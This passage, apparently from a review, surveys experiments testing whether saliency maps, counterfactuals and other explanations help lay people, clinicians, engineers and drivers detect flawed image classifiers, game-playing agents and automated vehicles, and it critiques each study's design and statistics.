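| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 71% | 55% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, birds | 76% | 58% | 0.50 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66% | 64% | 0.04 |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions in every row. BagNet's results are especially discouraging because an unfaithful map can't explain them. As with the apartment-price model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues displayed in full, seeing how the model reached its answer did little to help people notice that the answer was wrong.

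The study had no group without maps because the labels were hidden, so that group would have had nothing to judge. It therefore can't show that maps raised acceptance, since people may lean towards answering "correct" whatever they see. It does show that these maps did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

In a harder version, participants saw four maps of the same picture, one for each of four possible labels, and tried to choose the correct label. With Grad-CAM maps of bird pictures, they succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right and 26% when it was wrong. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time.

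Participants liked the explanations anyway. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people would use it instead. People were willing to give up more accuracy for explanations when errors would do more harm. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving.

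In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. One group saw only this information. Some participants also saw a heat map, made either with Grad-CAM or with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of the image that best support the label. Others saw something close to a placebo, a map from a separate program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. A final group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

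| Shown besides the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the map that ignored the classifier did about as well as the real ones. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, Extremal Perturbation maps and similar images made people significantly worse at judging the classifier's labels. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the test pictures, half of which contained tiny changes designed to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group judging dogs did.

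The results for maps improved when Nguyen and colleagues left out the doctored pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, accuracy then rose from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a map. But the map that ignored the classifier also raised accuracy, which it cannot have done by conveying information about the classifier. Perhaps pointing out the main object helps, or perhaps any map makes people accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right.

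### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors reading chest X-rays have much more knowledge to check a heat map against than lay people identifying birds or dog breeds. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The clinicians read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. All of them saw an AI's ratings for some patients, and about half also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

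For some patients, the ratings came from a deliberately biased model. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. In an example from the University of Michigan, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without maps and 9.1 with them. This difference of about 2 points could be due to chance.

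The maps may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, and a benefit at the top of that range would have undone more than half of the damage. Even then, clinicians following a biased model would have done worse than they did alone.

One reason may be that the maps required further inference. A clinician who saw colour on a shoulder bone had to realize that bone density reveals age, that the model was using age as a shortcut, and that its rating for this patient was therefore worthless. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

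Saliency maps also added little for specialists working with an ordinary model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

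### Predicting what the classifier will do

If saliency maps help people understand how a classifier works, people who see them should be able to predict its behaviour on pictures it hasn't labelled. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people whether a network would recognize the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar ones. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half of the participants saw saliency maps on these examples, and everyone earned 50 pence per correct answer.

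Participants with heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). That difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14, and random guessing would have given 50%.

The maps did affect what people noticed. Participants who saw them mentioned more of the features that a map can highlight, such as a particular part of the animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether the maps also drew attention away from properties that a map rarely shows, such as colour and contrast, which no patch represents because they belong to the whole picture.

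Kim and colleagues found similar difficulties in a simpler task. They showed people four maps of one picture and asked which label the classifier had chosen. For BagNet, the correct map is always the one with the most red. With pictures of birds, participants still picked it only 50% of the time when the classifier was right and 30% when it was wrong, apparently because the four maps looked much alike.

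### Finding a flaw that nobody has mentioned

In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, which Alqaraawi and colleagues recount, a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies from pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. Participants rightly trusted it less after seeing maps of its predictions. However, the same people judged it first without maps and then with them, and no control group judged it twice without maps. The snow was also an unusually obvious shortcut.

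Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a similar flaw in a classifier of ten dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed always appeared against its own background, such as blue sky for chihuahuas and bamboo for Yorkshire terriers. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells such classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

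The results depended heavily on the type of map. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the picture, a sound classifier received an average rating of 3.8 and the flawed one 2.0. With plain gradient maps, the averages were 3.9 and 2.4. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture changes step by step from a blank image to the real one, the flawed classifier scored higher, 3.1 against 2.8.

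Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that participants rejected this classifier less firmly than ones with other bugs. Most said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants did firmly reject classifiers that were trained on random labels or had a scrambled final layer, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong, which they hardly needed the maps to notice.

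The SmoothGrad result is still better than that summary suggests, since a fall from 3.8 to 2.0 is large on a five-point scale. But every participant saw some kind of map, so the maps may not have caused the fall. A person might have become suspicious just from noticing that all the chihuahuas stood in front of the same sky.

The 2022 experiment fixed this problem and also separated people who knew what to look for from people who didn't. Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur of the background. Each cue appeared with only one label. To test whether a classifier relied on a cue, they added it to pictures that the classifier had given a different label. They counted the classifier as flawed if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's label, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

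They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested concept scores, which measure how much a label depends on a concept the user names in advance, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median rating out of 5.

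| | Sound, not warned | Flawed, not warned | Sound, warned | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, SmoothGrad maps lowered the flawed classifier's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound one at 4. That doubt is useful if it leads to an investigation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant neither rejected nor approved the flawed classifier. A warning didn't make the maps more effective. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed classifier.

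Adebayo and colleagues also scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map with all its colour on the hospital tag, where 1 would be a perfect match. On hand X-rays, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.56 for classifiers that ignored it. On dog images, they scored 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that ignored it. An engineer who saw colour on the tag would therefore learn very little about whether the classifier used it. For the blur, maps scored only about 0.2 on hand X-rays, even when the classifier depended on it.

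An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never see a map of it. Suppose the tag appears on 2% of X-rays and the engineer inspects maps for 50 randomly chosen images. The chance that none of the 50 has a tag is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. An engineer who does suspect the tag can test it directly, without a map, by pasting it onto other X-rays and checking whether the labels change, which is how the researchers confirmed the flaw.

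### Telling people about the limits

If people rarely discover a model's weaknesses from its maps, developers could tell them what those weaknesses are. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers filed their plan in advance. A representative sample of 418 UK adults each judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a saliency map, and a score for how reliable the AI was likely to be on that image.

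The groups differed only in their introduction to the system. One saw no example predictions, while others saw a confident prediction, an unconfident one, or both. The last group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction and its map, even though the lesion was the same.

Learning about the limitation significantly changed ratings of individual predictions, compared with seeing no examples, but it affected calibration only under some measures of the AI's actual performance. It had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system. Seeing a confident example rather than an unconfident one made no difference. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 lesions, which isn't surprising, because participants didn't learn which predictions were right.

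Ventura and colleagues think the particular lesions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of lesions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the AI's actual performance. The introduction explained about 3%. But part of that 31% would appear even if people ignored what they saw. Someone who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70% will look perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it is right 50% of the time. The set explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is better evidence of how much people reacted to what they saw.

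All the participants saw saliency maps, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the maps. It does suggest that a general warning at the start helps little when people cannot interpret the maps.

### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of heat maps. In a Siemens factory, workers inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heat map of the image regions that contributed to that score.

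In the table, overruling a wrong prediction counts as a hit and overruling a correct one counts as a false alarm. d′ and c again come from group averages. Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on defective items and their accuracy on faultless ones (or on X-rays with lesions and X-rays without).

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with map |
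|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct predictions overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Criterion c | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The factory result favors heat maps. Workers with maps caught more of the AI's mistakes and accepted more of its correct predictions, at the same speed of about five seconds per picture. Their threshold for accepting a prediction hardly moved, so the improvement came from telling good predictions from bad ones. One weakness is that the AI's accuracy implies it was wrong on only 3 to 14 of the 200 pictures, so each worker's rate of overruling it when it was wrong is based on few cases.

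The radiologists' balanced accuracy also improved, by 4.7 points, and Senoner and colleagues count this as a second success. But most of the change was that radiologists accepted the AI's predictions more often. Those with maps overruled fewer of its correct predictions, but also fewer of its wrong ones. Sensitivity rose only slightly. This resembles the pattern in the invented example of the hundred clips.

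### Why the maps worked in the factory

Expertise alone cannot explain the difference, since the radiologists and Jabbour's clinicians were experts too. The factory workers could also quickly check by eye whether the product was defective. Their screen always included a picture of a faultless product, so when the map highlighted a spot, a worker could compare it with the same spot on the reference picture and see whether a component was missing. In terms of the cost-of-checking account, checking took very little effort because the map highlighted the alleged defect itself.

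A radiologist can look at the highlighted region too, but a lesion may be a faint shadow, and there is no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with. An ambiguous shadow may start to look like a lesion once a map has highlighted it. With dog breeds, lay people could see that the map highlighted a dog's face without knowing whether the face belonged to the predicted breed. In all of these cases the map directs attention to the right place, but whether that helps depends on how well the viewer can judge what is there.

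This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The factory AI was also more accurate than the X-ray AI (95.6% balanced accuracy against 82.2%), and the two experiments differed in many other ways. A better test would use the same products and the same AI, and take the reference picture away from half of the workers. If the explanation is correct, the maps should help those workers much less.

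Finding an unknown flaw is harder because an engineer can't confirm it by inspecting the highlighted region. The engineer can see that an X-ray has a hospital tag on it, but not whether the network relied on the tag. A sound network's map may highlight the tag as well.

Heat maps are also of limited use when the AI has missed a defect. Workers with maps found 93.0% of the defective products, up from 82.0% with the score alone, but the AI found 92.9% by itself. In the X-ray task, the AI found only 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions. Radiologists found 90.4% with or without maps, though the maps helped them avoid some false alarms.

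## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

A factory worker can compare a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product, but someone watching a controller has no such reference, because a controller makes a long series of choices and several actions may be reasonable at any moment. A controller can also perform well for bad reasons, in which case an observer sees nothing wrong. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with reinforcement learning agents (policies acting in an environment) that play simple video games. Experiments with games are inexpensive and injure nobody, and researchers can train an agent to have a particular flaw.

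### The agent that read the answers

The best evidence that heat maps help people comes from a flawed agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained to play Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, whose brightness showed the move that a strong expert agent would most probably make. The flawed agent was trained to imitate the expert, so it could copy the move shown by the pixels. A second agent was trained in the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to learn from the game. Both agents scored at least as well as the human benchmark, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Like the driving network that brakes only when the brake lights ahead come on, the flawed agent should do well until its clue disappears.

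Greydanus and colleagues showed videos of both agents to 31 students and asked which one had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| Agent judged more robust | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Sound agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The maps also changed what students thought the flawed agent was using. Before seeing them, 67.7% named the ball, and afterwards the same percentage named the hint pixels.

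The heat maps succeeded here, leading most students to a flaw that plain video could not have exposed. The question also had students choose between two agents. If the maps merely made every agent look more competent, they would not have changed which agent students chose, so the result is evidence that the maps helped students tell the agents apart, and not just that they shifted overall trust.

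The design has weaknesses, though. All the students saw the plain videos first, so their second answers also benefited from a second viewing. Repeating the question just after something new appears on the screen also strongly suggests to them that their answer should change. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the shift came from the maps.

The shift was also small in absolute terms, a net change of seven students. The totals don't show how many switched in each direction. If seven switched to the sound agent and none switched away, chance would produce a result that lopsided less than 2% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 9% of the time.

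Greydanus and colleagues planted a flaw that is unusually easy to recognize on a map. The hint pixels sat at the top of the screen, away from the ball and paddle, so anyone who knew Breakout could see that an agent should not use them. Reliance on brake lights is harder to recognize as a flaw, because a sound driving policy should respond to them too. The students also had a sound agent for comparison, whereas an engineer usually has one controller and has to decide whether its map looks normal.

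Even under these favourable conditions, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the sound agent after seeing the maps. At least three of them correctly named the hint pixels as the flawed agent's main source of information but did not conclude that the other agent was more robust. Greydanus and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the eight students who still preferred the flawed agent may have become either more or less confident in it.

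The same researchers also tried maps on agents with flaws that nobody had planted. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents kept failing to avoid the ghosts, and the maps showed that these agents were not tracking them. This led the researchers to inspect the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero for being caught. They drew a hypothesis from the map and found support for it in the reward function, which is a sensible way to use a map. But they already knew that these agents played badly, and an engineer who had watched Pac-Man run into ghosts might have checked the reward for being caught without seeing a map.

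### Predicting and describing what an agent does

If a map shows what an agent is acting on, people who see it should be better at predicting the agent's next move. Iyer, Li and colleagues tested this with 40 people and an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man (*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, 2018). To make the map, they erased one object at a time from the screen and recorded how the agent's estimate of its future reward changed. Unlike the squared score in the blurring method, this change can be positive or negative, so the map distinguishes objects that raise the estimate from objects that lower it.

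Participants watched clips that ended just before an important move. Half then saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and half saw saliency maps of those frames. People with maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly, compared with 56.5% for people with screenshots. The standard error of that difference is nearly 4 percentage points, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

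The comparison was also odd because the maps replaced the screenshots instead of being added to them. People with maps couldn't clearly see the walls or tell what each object was, but they did as well as people with screenshots. Engineers normally get the image and the map together, and this experiment does not measure what the map adds to the image.

In one of the ten test clips, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards ordinary pellets. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, as a human player might. Of those with maps, 60% correctly expected it to carry on down. Maps may be most useful when an agent pursues a different goal from the one the viewer would pursue in its place. However, the screenshot group did significantly better on another clip, and with ten clips to choose from, it is easy to find one that supports almost any explanation.

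In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent chose one of four places to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. One group saw only this, while the others also saw saliency maps, "reward bars", or both. A reward bar shows how much of one kind of reward the agent expects from an action, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or a penalty for damaging a friendly city.

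At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, they found a significant benefit from reward bars (p = 0.012). The benefit from maps was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

More explanation did not reliably produce better predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, when the simple rule "it attacks whatever has the least health" would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

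The most relevant result for error detection involves a bug that the researchers had not planted. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random, which included attacking its own side, and the resulting penalties became part of its reward forecasts. After training, the random actions stopped, but the forecasts still included penalties for damaging allies, even when the agent attacked an enemy. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

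A saliency map could hardly have revealed this bug, because an overly pessimistic forecast has no location on the screen. But even among people who saw the right kind of explanation, most missed the bug. Maps did seem to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen maps.

### Choosing which moments to show

An agent can play for thousands of steps, so someone has to choose which ones to show people. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) compared the effect of this choice with that of adding saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents: one with the game's normal rewards, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

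The 134 participants watched video summaries of each agent, made from five short scenes. Some summaries used random scenes. For others, an algorithm selected scenes where, by the agent's own estimate, its best move was much better than its second-best, and skipped scenes that looked too similar. Half of the participants saw saliency maps on top of the video. Participants then chose, from each pair of agents, the one they would want to play on their behalf. The table gives the share of choices in which they picked the agent with the higher score, which would be 50% if they guessed.

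| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 54% | 65% |
| Selected scenes | 70% | 71% |

People who saw random scenes without maps did little better than guessing. Selecting the scenes helped significantly (p = 0.014). Adding maps to random scenes might have helped (p = 0.062), but adding them to well-selected scenes made almost no difference.

In another task, participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Maps did not improve their scores, although the task seems well suited to them. On random scenes, the average score was lower with maps (0.73) than without them (1.5). Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the score, and their p-value of 0.965 implies that a test for harm would have given about 0.035. On selected scenes, the average scores were 2.5 without maps and 2.55 with them. Participants who saw maps with the selected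 scenes wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, mainly because more of them realized that the agents paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

Participants with maps were not noticeably more confident or satisfied than those without, so the experiment does not support the worry that maps inflate confidence. Participants with maps may have ignored them. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting, and some complained that it was hard to follow in a moving video. A map on a still image, which an engineer can study for a minute, could have a stronger effect in either direction.

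Selecting scenes by the agent's own estimates can miss scenes that matter to people, a weakness this experiment did not test. For example, a driving policy that has never learned to account for pedestrians will estimate about the same reward whether it brakes or not, so the algorithm will not select the scene with the pedestrian.

### Watching an agent get worse

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether demonstrations of behaviour can help people notice that an agent has become worse. Their agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls worth different numbers of points and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed replacing the agent's policy with the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections so far. Participants knew that an update could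 make the agent worse, and most could accept or reject each one.

The 280 participants saw different things before deciding. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback. Another group saw both on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically.

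The choice of board made a large difference to error detection. When an update had made the agent worse on average over 18 different boards, people who saw the most contrasting board judged the update correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the feedback board did so only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Those who saw the most contrasting board also judged helpful updates slightly better, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

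Viewers of the feedback board were not necessarily careless. The system picked each new policy for its agreement with corrections on boards like that one, so the policy tended to look good there. In the control group, updates improved the score on the feedback board 74% of the time but the average score across all boards only 65% of the time. Viewers could therefore see a real improvement that did not generalize. A developer who demonstrates a driving policy on the scenes that prompted its last round of training would create the same impression.

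Contrasting demonstrations also helped participants decide when to rely on their agent. At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent should play a round for a cash bonus. Among people who had seen contrasting boards, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference. Relying more on better agents is what calibrated trust should look like, and Solomon and colleagues measured it through participants' choices instead of asking how much they trusted the agent.

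Participants could not tell that the contrasting boards were better. Average satisfaction was 4.98 with the feedback board and 4.90 with the contrasting one, and they rated the feedback board significantly higher for showing how their corrections had changed the agent. Buçinca and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in the meal experiment.

The system found the contrasting boards by running both policies on candidate boards and comparing their scores. Anyone who can do that can also average the scores to see which policy is better, without a human viewer. Human judgment is useful only when the score omits something people care about, and then the boards with the largest difference in score may not be the most revealing. A developer could instead look for scenes where the two policies choose different actions, which requires no score. Solomon and colleagues mention earlier work that proposed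 this, but their experiment does not test it.

The experiment also had no group that saw saliency maps, so it does not show that demonstrations work better than maps. The Pac-Man experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, and in it better scenes helped more than maps did. Together, the two experiments make a reasonable case for working on which behaviour to show before adding saliency maps to it. But behaviour alone is not always enough. No selection of ordinary Breakout scenes would have revealed the hint-pixel agent's reliance on its hints, because the hints were present in all of them. An intervention test, with the hints removed or falsified, probably would have.

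### Showing what could have been different

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change that would have made the agent act differently. For example, an agent playing Pac-Man takes a detour, and an edited image shows that without the ghost, the agent would have gone straight to the pill. If the edit is correct, it shows the direction of the effect, which a saliency map does not.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained an image generator to make counterfactual edits and tested them on three Pac-Man agents with different goals. Participants saw five game states per agent and had to identify the object that mattered most to it. They were right for 0.8 of the three agents on average without counterfactuals and 1.65 with the generator's images, a significant improvement. But the images made no significant difference when participants had to choose which agent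 should play for them, either to survive longest or to score most. Huber and colleagues point out that knowing an agent's strategy is not enough to judge whether it suits the goal. In Pac-Man, a cautious agent can survive longer than one that hunts ghosts and still score less.

The improvement in understanding may be smaller than it looks. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or finished suspiciously fast. This removed seven people from the group with the new images and nobody from the group without counterfactuals, whose members could not fail the first check. The people who remained in the group with the new images may therefore have been more diligent on average.

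Many of the images also misrepresented the agent. When the researchers fed the edited images back to the Pac-Man agents, the agents chose the intended action for only 46% to 59% of the new method's images and 20% to 28% of an older method's. Yet people who saw the older method's images identified 1.18 objects, more than people who saw none. Perhaps even a failed edit draws attention to the right object. If so, good scores on this task are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

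Huber and colleagues describe an experiment by Olson and colleagues in which counterfactual images helped users tell a flawed Space Invaders agent from a normal one. The flawed agent could not see the laser cannon, and the images repeatedly changed other objects but not the cannon. Like the hint pixels, this flaw was planted and involved a single visible object, and users had a normal agent for comparison.

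In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tried counterfactuals on crashes by an agent driving on a simulated highway, which are closer to a real controller failure. Their program takes the actions that led to a crash and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it, preferably one that changes only a few recent actions and still works if the other cars behave differently. It produces advice such as "slow down two steps earlier".

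Sixty people, not selected for expertise, studied ten crashes with explanations. Half saw the complete alternative sequence, while the others saw only which action the agent should have changed. Everyone then diagnosed nine new crashes without explanations.

| | Complete alternative | Only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Found a way to avoid the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

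The extra information did not help, but people who received it rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.034). Of the agent studies described here, this one comes closest to showing that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more competent. The evidence for the rise in confidence is weak, however. Gajcin and Dusparic compared eight ratings with one-tailed tests, and none of the four significant differences would remain significant after the simplest correction for eight comparisons. Confidence in one's understanding of an agent is also different from trust in the agent, and ratings of the explanations' trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

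### Safe and unsafe agents

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of both safe and unsafe agents, so it can show whether explanations help people recognize the unsafe ones. The agents steered past obstacles towards a goal while an attacker forced them to take harmful actions at risky moments. The safe agents had one of three safety mechanisms, and the unsafe agents had none. Each of the 270 participants saw one of three explanations: estimates of future reward and risk at particular moments, a graph that summarized the whole policy, or the graph with the estimates added. They answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

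| Correct answers | Unsafe agents | Safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates | 48% | 69% |
| Policy graph | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with estimates | 60% | 77% |

People understood the unsafe agents less well than the safe ones with every kind of explanation. Optimism could explain part of that gap, since a person who expects every agent to succeed will be right only about the safe ones. The averages cover three different questions, so they can't separate optimism from poor understanding. Adding the estimates to the graph did not improve understanding of unsafe agents, and the gain of under 4 points for safe agents is no larger than its standard error.

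Participants also judged which of two agents was safer, one with a safety mechanism and one without. In eight of the nine groups, 70% to 93% chose correctly. But participants had already watched a video of the unprotected agent failing under attack and another of a protected agent succeeding, and Shefin and colleagues acknowledge that seeing these outcomes influenced the choice. No group saw only the videos, so it is unknown how much the explanations contributed. In the ninth group, only 40% chose the safer agent, although about half of the participants reported high confidence.

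The graphs were also not very faithful. They matched the unprotected agent's action under attack 43% of the time, and the protected agents' actions only 32% to 34% of the time. Yet people answered more questions correctly about the protected agents, so they were probably not relying on the accuracy of the graphs' predictions.

### Counting trust as success

Some researchers who study agents also treat greater trust as a goal. Greydanus and colleagues call convincing people to trust these agents "a notable hurdle", and Shefin and colleagues worry that practitioners will disregard safety methods they do not trust. But both studies gave participants a flawed agent to detect, and a high trust rating is hard to interpret without one.

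*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a system that draws graphs of how quantities in a strategy game affect one another while an agent plays, such as how building more barracks leads to more soldiers. One stated aim of the study was to find out whether understanding an agent better increases trust in it. Eight experienced players used the graphs and then rated three statements from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act in line with the explanations, 4.00 for being able to anticipate the agents' next moves, and 4.75 for the explanations' consistency with the agents' strategies.

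Zhang and colleagues interpret these ratings as strong trust. But the experts rated only this system, after using it with a researcher available to explain confusing parts, and they never saw an agent that deserved a low rating. The agent may well have deserved its 4.38, but the experts might have given the same rating to a broken agent with an equally tidy graph.

The study includes one objective test, in which each expert answered one question about what would happen next in the game with the graph and another without it. Without the graph, they could still see earlier game states and a different kind of explanation. All eight answers with the graph were correct, compared with four of the eight without it. That is encouraging, but with so few answers the difference could be chance (p = 0.125 when comparing each expert's two answers). One question was which type of unit would be affected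 first if the enemy built more of another type, and the arrows in the graph depict almost exactly that. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, which is a fair description of the prediction test.

The trust ratings would be much more informative if the researchers also tested a flawed agent. They could train a second agent on a faulty reward, draw its graph with the same software, and show it to half of the experts without telling them about the fault. If the ratings drop, the graphs help experts judge the agent's quality. If the ratings stay near 4.4, the graphs are producing trust regardless of the agent's quality.

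## Studies of explanations in automated vehicles

Someone supervising a moving car may have a second or two to react, after hours in which nothing went wrong, whereas an expert can study a graph of a game agent for as long as they like. A driver's duties depend on the car's level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. In a Level 4 car, everyone on board can be a passenger. An explanation that calms a passenger may do no harm, but it could be dangerous for a Level 2 driver, whose doubts help keep the car safe.

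### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested whether errors in an explanation affect what people think of the driving. Each of the 232 participants watched nine simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, three times each, and read and heard a different explanation every time. In one drive, the car slows for a pedestrian. The three explanations were the correct one ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"), one with the wrong reason (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian), and one that also got the action wrong (merging right because of a cyclist).

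| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The driving was identical in all three versions, so only the explanations can have caused the drop in the first row. In this experiment, trust changed with the explanation even though participants could all see the driving on screen and judge it for themselves.

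This can be rational, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist has made a perception error, and the next one might matter. Participants also lost more confidence when the wrong action would have caused a crash if the car had taken it. Whether they were right to lose confidence depends on how faithful the explanation is. An error in the explanation is a useful warning if the explanation comes from the same computation that steers the car, but it may reveal nothing about the driving if a separate program writes the explanation. The participants had no way to tell which kind they were hearing, and the same problem arises with the written reasoning that some newer driving policies produce.

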